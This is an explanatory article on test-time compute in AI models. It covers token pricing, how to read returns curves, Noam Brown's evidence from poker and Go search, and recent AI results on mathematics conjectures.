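# Diminishing returns to test-time compute, and Noam Brown's case for when extra thinking pays off

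## What test-time compute is and how to read a returns curve

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question. Training compute is what the developer uses beforehand to make the model. For several years AI companies improved their language models mainly by increasing training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and whose scores rose the longer it worked. Increasing test-time compute has since become a second way to get better answers. Researchers disagree about how well it works, because on many tests each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

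### Tokens, chains of thought and budgets

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of a word. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens come to about 75 words in English (*Understanding and counting tokens*). The model writes one token at a time, and each takes another pass of computation, so an answer twice as long needs about twice the compute (Raschka, *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference*, 2025).

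A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model uses it to work through steps, check them, and switch approaches when one isn't working. Most language models will write one if a user asks them to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to use a long chain of thought productively, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching right answers. This training matters because a model gains little from extra tokens if it can't use them well. The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives an example in which reinforcement learning let a model benefit from chains of thought about 30 times longer than before, and the extra length raised the score more than the training did at a fixed length.

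OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from users but bills them for it at the same rate as the visible answer. The price tracker ModelIndex.ai lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at $40 per million output tokens (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). At that price a 300-word answer, about 400 tokens, costs 1.6 cents. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which is within the usual range for OpenAI's models, the same answer costs about 82 cents, not counting the charge for the question.

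Training, by contrast, is paid for once, and the developer can spread the cost over every later use. A $100 million training run would cost ten cents per answer over a billion answers, and one cent per answer over ten billion. The 82 cents does not shrink with use, because each new question needs its own chain of thought. Epoch AI draws the same contrast in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), though it expects the price of any given level of performance to keep falling.

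A budget is the most tokens, money or time that a model may spend on one task. OpenAI lets developers set the reasoning effort, which on some models ranges from "none" to "max", and cap the number of output tokens. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return no visible answer, and the developer still pays for the tokens.

Actual spending can fall well short of the budget. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 mathematics problems, with a budget of up to four times the tokens of a single answer. Writing three answers and then picking one cost about 3.5 times as much as answering once. Writing one answer, criticising it and revising it where needed cost only 1.9 times as much. A chart with the budget on its horizontal axis would put both results at the same position along that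 axis, so it helps to check whether a chart plots the budget or actual spending.

A plot of performance against test-time compute is a returns curve. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define it formally as

G(B) = E[U(o_B)]

Here o_B is the output of a method that may use at most a budget B, and U is the score of that output, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is the average over all the tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. The word "scaling" here does not imply that performance rises with the budget. The curve describes a model combined with a method of using the budget, so one model can have a different curve for each method.

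### Ways to spend more on one answer

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is a longer chain of thought. This needs little coordination because all the compute goes to one line of reasoning, but the model has to detect and correct its own early mistakes.

Another way is to draw many samples (separate attempts at the same problem) and choose one by majority vote, by running a test, or by having a second model score them. Some systems score lines of reasoning before they are finished and extend only the promising ones.

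A model can also run for longer with tools such as a code interpreter or a command line, thinking between tool calls. Yang and colleagues allowed 393,216 tokens for such a run, compared with 131,072 for an answer in mathematics or programming.

Finally, several agents (models that take actions with tools over many steps) can work at once. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) allotted 100 agents to each task, sometimes working alone and sometimes in teams.

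### The o1 chart

Most of the argument draws on a figure in OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its two panels plot accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. The vertical axis shows the share of problems the model solves on a single try. The horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. In the test-time panel, the points rise in a nearly straight line.

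OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. Ord reads the test-time panel as a rise from roughly 20% to 80% over almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute. Epoch AI repeats those figures but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from slopes that outsiders estimated from a few dots. OpenAI never published the hundredfold figure, though it is a good outside estimate.

Other cases give the estimate some support. Ord finds almost the same climb for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and a similar one for many of OpenAI's models on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Ord also notes exceptions, where the curve flattens below 80% or has a different slope, often a worse one. o1 is also outdated, as OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

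The same announcement also reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem. A majority vote among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. These gains of nine and nineteen points work out to about five and six points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about thirty in the test-time panel. Part of the gap comes from the starting point, since a model at 74% has mostly the hardest problems left, but the gap also shows why any statement about returns has to specify how the extra compute was used.

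### The arithmetic of logarithmic returns

A straight line on a logarithmic axis has a simple formula:

S = a + b·log10(C)

Researchers call returns logarithmic when each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. The equation is S = a + b log₁₀ C, where S is the score in percentage points, C is the compute as a multiple of the smallest budget on the chart, a is the score at that budget, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. If the score rises from 20 at the smallest budget to 80 at a hundred times that budget, then a = 20 and b = 30, because a hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases.

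To gain ten points, the compute has to grow by a factor of 10^(10/30), which is about 2.15. That factor is the same wherever on the line the ten points lie, but the amount it multiplies keeps growing:

| Score | Compute needed | Extra compute for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | – |
| 30% | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 46.4 | 24.9 |
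| 80% | 100 | 53.6 |

Going from 70% to 80% takes more compute than reaching 70%. The slope of the formula, b/(C·ln 10), gives the rate of gain, which here is about 13/C points per unit of compute. That rate is 13 at the smallest budget of one unit, 1.3 at ten units, and 0.13 at a hundred. As long as the price of a token stays the same, the gain per extra dollar also falls in proportion to 1/C.

On a linear axis running from 1 to 100, the straight line becomes a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. The score passes 50% within the first tenth of the chart's width, reaches about 71% at the middle, and gains nine more points across the right half. A reader who sees only this version may think the model has all but stopped improving by the middle, but the right half is a single doubling of compute and adds as many points as each doubling before it. On the logarithmic version alone, it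 is easy to miss that the last dot uses a hundred times as much compute as the first.

Repeated sampling suggests how such a curve can arise. A problem that a model solves on 10% of its tries needs about 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate it needs about 230 tries, and at 0.1% about 2,300. If a test has equal numbers of problems at each of these success rates, every tenfold increase in tries lets the model solve another group of the same size. This works only if something can identify the successful try. Under that condition, Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times per problem in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) and got nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes over much of the range. Ord reprints their charts in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how to read charts of this kind.

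The straight line cannot continue forever. At 1,000 times the starting compute, the formula gives 110%, above the maximum score of 100%. Over a wide enough range, the points form an S that is flat at the bottom and top. The climb from 20% to 80% is its nearly straight middle.

A better model also moves the curve, and that effect needs to be separated from the effect of a bigger budget. A model that needs a third of the compute for the same score shifts the whole line to the left. With b at 30, the shift is worth about 14 points at any budget along the straight part. Ord would count a steeper line or a higher plateau as more impressive progress. Telling these changes apart requires results for both models at overlapping budgets, which companies don't always publish. Ord's example is the first ARC-AGI results for o3, the successor to o1. The low-compute version of o3 used more than ten times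 the compute of the low-compute o1, and the high-compute version more than a thousand times, so the chart allowed no like-for-like comparison.

### Three shapes that people call diminishing returns

In discussions of o1, "diminishing returns" usually means a logarithmic rise. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, says the o1 chart shows accuracy rising linearly as compute rises exponentially. On such a curve, spending more always raises the score, but each additional point costs more than the last.

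A plateau is a budget beyond which more compute no longer raises performance. A commenter under the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* described one, writing that search at test time "asymptotes hard", so that further progress soon needs a smarter model. Wang and colleagues report that a single large team of collaborating agents stops improving as it grows. A plateau and a logarithmic rise are hard to tell apart when compute is on a linear axis, because both look flat on the right. On a logarithmic axis, the rise stays straight while the plateau bends. The test itself can also cause a bend, since a curve that flattens at 98% probably does so because almost no questions are left to get right.

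Performance can also fall as the budget grows. Yang and colleagues let five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 coding problems and then choose one, within four times the budget of a single answer. Accuracy was 8.6 points lower than when the models answered once. Much of the loss came from the choosing stage, which sometimes returned no usable choice, and the team counted those cases as failures. When they kept the first available program instead, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost. So a drop in a returns curve may come from the procedure around the model, and does not prove that the extra thinking made the model's ideas worse.

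When a returns curve plateaus or falls, it makes sense to stop adding compute or to use it some other way. A logarithmic rise has no such stopping point. In the o1 example, going from 1 unit to 10 takes nine more units and adds 30 points, and going from 10 to 100 takes ninety more and adds another 30. If a unit costs a cent, the second increase costs 90 cents; if a unit costs ten dollars, it costs $900. Whether 30 points are worth that depends on the problem, not on the formula. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, holds that they are worth a great deal for hard and valuable problems and that people undervalue the extra thinking. Ord, looking at much the same curves, stresses how fast the cost grows. They differ on when the next tenfold increase is worth its price.

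## Noam Brown's evidence from poker and Go

Brown formed this view before language models could reason at length, while building poker programs with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm during a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University. It came partly from a match that one of those programs lost.

### The match Claudico lost

The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player holds two private cards. Five shared cards appear in three stages, the flop, the turn and the river, with betting before the first stage and after each one. A full strategy would cover about 10^161 decision points, so research groups solved a smaller version of the game in advance. They grouped similar hands into buckets, played every hand in a bucket the same way, and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match the program mostly looked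 up its moves. Brown told the podcast No Priors that labs competing in the annual contest kept adding buckets, from 5,000 to 30,000 to 90,000, and that each bigger program beat the previous year's.

In spring 2015 Claudico, which Brown built with Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that it lost 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The slides for Brown's 2026 Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, give 9.1. The loss was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, so luck may have played some part.

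Brown drew a lesson from how the two sides used their time. Claudico had trained for about two months on a thousand processors and then "would act instantly", while the professionals stopped for five seconds to a minute in difficult spots. According to Ganzfried, though, Claudico already computed its strategy for the last betting round during the hand, and Doug Polk, one of the professionals, thought this was the strongest part of its play. Earlier in the hand, it rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in its tables, sometimes with bad results. In one hand, it had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips while its tables assumed it had put in about 7,000, and it folded cards with about a 33% chance of winning when 25% was enough to justify staying in. These details support Brown's argument, since Claudico did best where it computed during play.

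### What searching a subgame does

Libratus, Claudico's successor, computed much more of its strategy during the hand. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the method, called subgame solving. A subgame is everything that can still happen in a hand, given the shared cards and the bets so far.

The program starts with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, computed in advance. It looks up its moves in the blueprint until the third betting round. From then on, it uses the blueprint to estimate how likely each player is to hold particular private cards, and builds a detailed model of the rest of the hand, without buckets. It solves that model by repeatedly adjusting both players' strategies until neither could gain much by changing, then plays the move the solution gives. If the opponent then bets an amount outside the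 model, the program adds that exact bet and solves again, whereas Claudico would have rounded the bet.

Hidden cards make it harder to find the best move in poker than in chess, where the best move depends only on the position. In poker it also depends on what else the opponent could have done earlier. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and may sell it or play it. Selling earns 50 cents on average if the coin shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses the side, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, because playing then earns Player 1 the same as selling, whichever side came up. If the two selling prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

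The solver needs information from outside the subgame. For each hand the opponent might hold, the model lets the opponent choose between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff, an estimate of what that hand is worth if play stays close to the blueprint. This pushes the solver towards a strategy that the opponent can't exploit by steering play into the subgame.

In January 2017 Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about 24 better than Claudico's result. Besides the change in search, Libratus used about 15 million core hours of computation, compared with two to three million for Claudico, and it patched weaknesses overnight during the match.

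### How much the search was worth

Brown and Sandholm's experiments on three smaller poker games isolate the effect of search better. They measured exploitability, how much more a perfect opponent could win against a strategy than against optimal play. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, so ten units equal one big blind per 100 hands. The search columns show results for their most refined method.

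| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets, no search | 200 buckets, search | Most buckets, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, search made a 200-bucket strategy perform almost as well as one with 150 times as many buckets. In the turn game, a 200-bucket strategy with search did three times better than a 20,000-bucket strategy without it. A finer blueprint still improved results with search, most of all in the flop games.

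Brown usually cites a much larger number, and said on No Priors that adding search matched the effect of scaling the model and its training by about 100,000 times. Brown had scaled them by a factor of about 100 in three years of PhD work, and came to see that as "just a footnote".

The experiments above compare strategies at most 150 times apart in size, so a factor of 100,000 requires extrapolation, which can be done from the turn game's results. There, a hundredfold increase in buckets only halved exploitability, while search cut it sixfold. If every further hundredfold increase halved it again, a strategy without search would need about 180,000 times as many buckets to catch up. The true factor is probably lower, because with about 276,000 times as many buckets the game would no longer be bucketed at all, so bucketing would cause no loss.

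The 100,000 figure therefore reflects both how much search helped and how little larger blueprints improved play. Because those gains were so small, matching any decent improvement from another source would take an enormously larger blueprint. The figure does not mean that Libratus played 100,000 times better. The tables also omit the computer time each search took, so they compare play with and without search but don't show how the gains change with more search time.

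### Go with and without search

AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, combined a neural network with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. The search follows those moves and the likely replies, evaluates the positions it reaches, and uses the results to judge the first move. Brown points out in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds a move and was noticeably worse than top humans without that time.

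In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much search improved AlphaGo Zero's play. With five seconds of search per move, its Elo rating was 5,185. Without search, when the network always played its first choice, its rating was 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players:

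P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. A gap of 2,130 points implies odds of roughly 200,000 to one, though this figure comes from the formula because nobody plays enough games to observe it. The network on its own had already benefited greatly from search, because it learned from games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself while searching. The 2,130 points are the further gain from searching during play.

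### Exchanging training for thinking

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training compute and test-time compute can replace each other. Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method, to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Where Elo rose steeply with training compute, ten times the compute added about 500 points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

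Jones notes that a simple model gives the same two-thirds. In it, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two times in three. The odds of winning equal the ratio of compute, so each tenfold increase adds exactly 400 Elo points, which is a logarithmic return. Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence, but the model suggests why logarithmic returns might be common. More compute gives more chances at a good move, but each new chance is less likely to beat the best so far.

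Jones then varied the search at playing time from one position per move to 512. Each agent's strength followed an S-shaped curve as search increased. On a nine-by-nine board, an agent with ten times more training compute needed about fifteen times less search to play equally well. Conversely, ten times more search made up for about seven times less training compute. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

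Jones had expected thinking to need far less compute than training, and suggests that it can substitute so well because a search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which gives some support to the training half of Jones's result.

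Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the Hex experiment for Epoch AI in 2023 and found a second limit. Among weak agents, about 40 times more search could replace ten times the training compute. Close to perfect play, a bigger network alone was not enough, and agents improved only with more search. At perfect play, training and search could no longer replace each other, and one combination of the two needed the least compute.

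They also looked at language models, where extra compute per answer meant more samples or a chain of thought. Their estimates, relative to models such as GPT-4, depend heavily on the task:

| Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
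| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the result in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. Even there, extra thinking replaces at most a tenth as much training compute as in Brown's poker result, and the amount of thinking needed is enormous. They expected combined techniques to cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because techniques that work in similar ways overlap. These estimates predate reasoning models, and newer estimates exist.

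They also explain why companies had left this option mostly unused. The compute for one answer is roughly the square root of the compute for training, so a lab can feasibly multiply it a hundredfold for a few important questions. A company serving millions of users instead has an incentive to train more and use little compute per answer.

### What carries over to open questions

Jones's explanation does not depend on the rules of a game. A model working on one proof or one bug can use all its compute on that problem, whereas training has to prepare it for every problem it might face. This is probably the best reason to expect the lesson from poker to hold elsewhere.

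In Go and poker, the rules also specify every legal move, its exact effect, and who won, so a program can simulate the game accurately. Many real problems, such as choosing an engineering design or a medical treatment, have no such simulator, and a longer search through a faulty model of the world can make the answer worse. A faulty assumption can also make search worse in poker. Brown and Sandholm tested a simpler solver that assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. It often did well, but in the large flop game with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

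Brown accepts that the benefit varies by problem. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown contrasted a Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, with naming the capital of Bhutan, where two years of thought won't help someone who doesn't know. Games are more like Sudoku, but open questions vary in how easily their answers can be checked, which limits how far the analogy with games applies to them. Asked about unlimited compute, Brown agreed that a program could in principle find the right formal proof by trying every possible one, but added that thinking longer "clearly gets in diminishing returns".

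Monte Carlo tree search worked in Go but not in poker, and in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) Brown called the ways of using extra compute in those games "always relatively domain specific". A general method was still an open question then. OpenAI's o1 later provided one, a long chain of thought in ordinary text. Because this differs from the methods used in the games, evidence that extra thinking helps language models has to come from language models. In their notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the hosts value a unit of test-time compute at 1,000 to 10,000 times a unit of model size, but they don't define the unit.

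Search also needs a good starting point. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on handwritten rules for scoring positions. Nobody could write such rules for Go, so Go programs needed neural networks that learned to judge positions. Programs that learned without human games then became the strongest at Go, but Brown says in *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, that the same approach did not work very well in the video game StarCraft. Language models depend on what they first learn from human writing. A weak model given a lot of time may mostly produce more bad ideas, and Latent Space's hosts argue that this kind of reasoning could only have worked after GPT-4.

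Extra compute also looks more effective when measured by Elo than when applied to an open question. Slightly better moves win slightly more games, so each increase in search shows up in the rating. But a proof with one wrong step is still wrong, so a model can use ten times as much compute on it with no visible improvement until it finds the step that works.

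## Noam Brown's case for spending more on thinking in language models

Brown's case for more thinking in language models starts with reasoning tests, where models score higher when they spend longer on each question. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Brown said that this happens on "basically any reasoning benchmark". He compared it to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where a student with five hours for the whole paper will probably do much better than one with five minutes.

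### From seconds to weeks

The slides for Brown's Stanford lecture list how long OpenAI's models could think productively. o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Today's scaffolds work for days or weeks. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it keep working.

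Scaffolds are needed at that point because the model fills its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026), a note for mathematicians, puts a typical model's speed at 50 tokens per second and its context window at 400,000 tokens. At that speed a model writes 30,000 tokens in ten minutes and fills the window in a little over two hours. In a week it would write about 30 million tokens, 75 times what the window holds. For a model to work for days, software has to save the useful results and start the model again with room to think.

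Brown also argues that each new model can benefit from a larger budget than the last. In a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Testers could run a model of that era until its score stopped rising, but GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, with a reasonable scaffold, can work for weeks on some benchmarks before they plateau. OpenAI now releases a model every two or three months, so Brown thinks nobody finds out what one can do at its limit before the next arrives.

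Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. Brown cites its finding that models were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI also reports that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute, and that tasks which take a skilled person longer need more compute, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest ones first. However, the finding that models were still improving doesn't establish how fast, and a logarithmic rise would also fit it.

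### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

Brown uses GPT-5.5 as an example of progress that a table of scores can hide. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, about six weeks after GPT-5.4. The launch table gave one score per model on each benchmark, and GPT-5.5 led by only a few percentage points on some of them. Brown recalls that people doubted the new model for a few hours, until they tried it. He attributes the small leads to GPT-5.4 thinking for much longer at its highest setting than GPT-5.5 does, and says GPT-5.5 is substantially better at equal thinking time.

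Such an effect could be large. On the o1 line, a model that needs a third of the tokens to reach the same score as an older model scores about 14 points higher at equal budgets. If the older model uses three times as many tokens, the table shows the two models with equal scores.

Brown gave no figures for the real gap in the interview. According to the newsletter Natural20 (2026), GPT-5.5 launched at $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. It therefore had to reach the same result with fewer than half the tokens to be cheaper.

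Brown also has a commercial interest in this argument, because Brown's employer, OpenAI, earns more when customers buy more thinking. It charges 2.5 times the standard rate for priority access to GPT-5.5, according to the research newsletter SemiAnalysis. Brown gave a talk on test-time compute three days after the launch and published an essay on X on 8 June, partly because of the sceptical reception. This interest is a reason to give AISI's results more weight than Brown's account of GPT-5.5. However, in the essay Brown also criticises a habit that OpenAI shares, by asking companies to replace single scores with plots of performance against compute.

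### From a cent to a million dollars

Rising scores alone don't show that the extra compute is worth buying. Brown's argument about value goes back to Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024), a podcast episode recorded the day before o1's full release and published on 6 December. A time-stamped summary on TubeGraph places the argument about five minutes in. Brown said that a ChatGPT query cost about a cent, and that people would pay millions of dollars for solutions to some of society's most important problems. A million dollars is 100 million times a cent, which leaves room for spending per query to grow by eight orders of magnitude.

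Brown contrasted test-time compute with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The cost of pre-training had risen several thousandfold, from about $50,000 for GPT-2 to hundreds of millions of dollars for GPT-4, and another tenfold increase would cost billions. Brown called this a "soft wall" because bigger models would still be better, but at some point nobody could justify the price. Spending ten times as much on a one-cent answer adds only nine cents. Brown thought test-time compute was about where pre-training had been in the days of GPT-2, with room to grow a thousandfold.

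The eight orders of magnitude measure how much a buyer might spend on one answer, but not how much the answer would improve. Time is also a constraint. At GPT-5.5's launch price, a cent buys about 330 output tokens, or 250 words, and a million dollars buys 33 billion tokens, which one model writing 50 tokens per second would need 21 years to produce. Most of the range is therefore usable only if many copies of a model work at once, which Brown concedes is less efficient.

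In 21 months, Brown's upper figure nonetheless went from a thought experiment to roughly what a company will spend on one problem. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 would cost about $3.9 million at GPT-5.5's output price, although OpenAI ran a different, unreleased model.

### When extra thinking pays

Brown doesn't think every question deserves a large thinking budget, and in interviews he gives several conditions for when one is worthwhile. The most basic is that the model must already be good enough to use the time. He told Latent Space in 2025 that people underrate how much slow, deliberate thinking (System 2, in the terms popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman) depends on fast, intuitive thinking (System 1). A pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and adding reasoning to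 GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing.

Francois Chaubard, who interviewed Brown in a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, argued that a model that has only ever seen bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, will never think its way to merge sort, a much faster one. Brown agreed, but said that a model trained on varied material has some chance of finding the better method, and that it is then easy to see that the list sorts faster. On this view, more compute gives a model more chances to find a better method, while training determines how likely each one is to succeed.

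Brown has seen the same limit with poker software. Recent models made the algorithms from Brown's PhD run about 1,000 times faster. When Brown asked for a new algorithm better than anything published, the models failed, even with a lot of time. Brown attributes this to weak "research taste", the ability to pick out promising directions, and thinks they might eventually succeed with a more constraining scaffold.

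Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open mathematics problems in a single attempt. How much extra attempts would help depends on how that success rate is spread across problems. If the model had a 0.4% chance on every problem, 575 independent attempts would give it a 90% chance of solving any given problem. If it can solve one problem in 250 and has no chance on the others, extra attempts would not help. Rybin thinks the second case is mostly true, but would like to see more experiments.

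The question also has to depend more on reasoning than on recall, unlike the one about the capital of Bhutan. Brown added on No Priors that models do slightly better on factual questions with a little time to think, but that a week of thinking brings no further gain. He believes more thinking also helps outside mathematics, for example in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out from a picture where in the world they are.

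For extra thinking to pay off, someone must also be able to recognise a good answer, as with a completed Sudoku. Brown thinks reasoning can help even where a computer can't mark the result, and gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that investigates a question and writes a report. Deep Research has no easy test of success, but many people use it. Its popularity is good evidence that reasoning models are useful for such work, but weaker evidence about the returns to extra compute, because it doesn't show whether ten times the compute would make a report noticeably better.

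Finally, the user has to be able to wait. When the No Priors host asked whether people use too little test-time compute, Brown said it depends on the problem. Someone who gets an answer after a week can't steer the work along the way, and most people do better with quick exchanges. Brown thought users had "been striking the right balance" given the tools they had. So the claim that the field underestimates test-time compute is mainly about what models could do on hard problems, and is compatible with ordinary users still asking for quick replies.

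### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematics satisfies these conditions unusually well, and Brown's main example comes from there. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and for almost 80 years most mathematicians who worked on the problem believed it.

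In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Because δ is fixed, it eventually exceeds the shrinking term in Erdős's formula. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof, which outside mathematicians checked, relies on algebraic number theory, a field that few people working on the problem knew well.

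The first disproof came from an internal OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5, though people sometimes credit it to GPT-5.5 with a scaffold. OpenAI had not trained the newer model specifically for mathematics and gave it no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Staff were trying it on a collection of Erdős problems, at a budget that Brown calls "dirt cheap".

After the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the disproof from GPT-5.5 with a small hint, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. On No Priors, Brown describes a similar route, in which someone asked GPT-5.5 to list ways of attacking the problem, told it to explore a promising one further, and repeated this until it arrived at the disproof. Brown infers that a general scaffold could do the same without help, by asking for a list of strategies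 and then investigating every one. Brown's rough guess at the cost is $1,000 to $100,000. If that is right, anyone with the money could have disproved the conjecture before OpenAI did.

The weak point is the word "promising". The people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that the conjecture was false and roughly what the disproof looked like. A scaffold without that knowledge also has to spend compute on the wrong turns. If the model lists ten strategies and each leads to ten more, a person with the right hints follows one path, while the scaffold may have to follow a hundred. In the mathematicians' companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Fields medalist Tim Gowers discusses how one might measure the complexity of a proof that AI finds with hints, and notes that such a measure leaves out the time it takes to explore the tree of possible hints.

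Two later results make Brown's guess more believable. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a scaffold in which some agents propose strategies, others attack them, and a further check decides whether a strategy is ready to become a proof plan. Running offline on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scaffold reached the central construction of the unit distance disproof in 15 rounds. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) tested a simple agent on a related conjecture about sums and products of numbers, which human mathematicians had just disproved with ideas inspired by OpenAI's result. The agent plans, writes and reviews a proof, using the same prompts for any problem. It produced a correct disproof in seven of eight trials, using an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens.

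But in both cases the answer was already public, so the researchers knew which problem was worth the effort. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens without that knowledge. Each model had one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and its other 66 attempts failed after reaching the $300 limit. Astra's budget tool showed only about $160 spent when it had used the full $300, so it might have used its budget better with accurate information.

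The $300 limit is below Brown's range, so GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't refute his guess. But someone in April 2026 would not have known which famous conjecture was within reach, so the cost of one discovery has to include the failed attempts on the others. Giving GPT-5.5 $1,000 for each of the 68 would cost $68,000, and $100,000 for each would cost $6.8 million.

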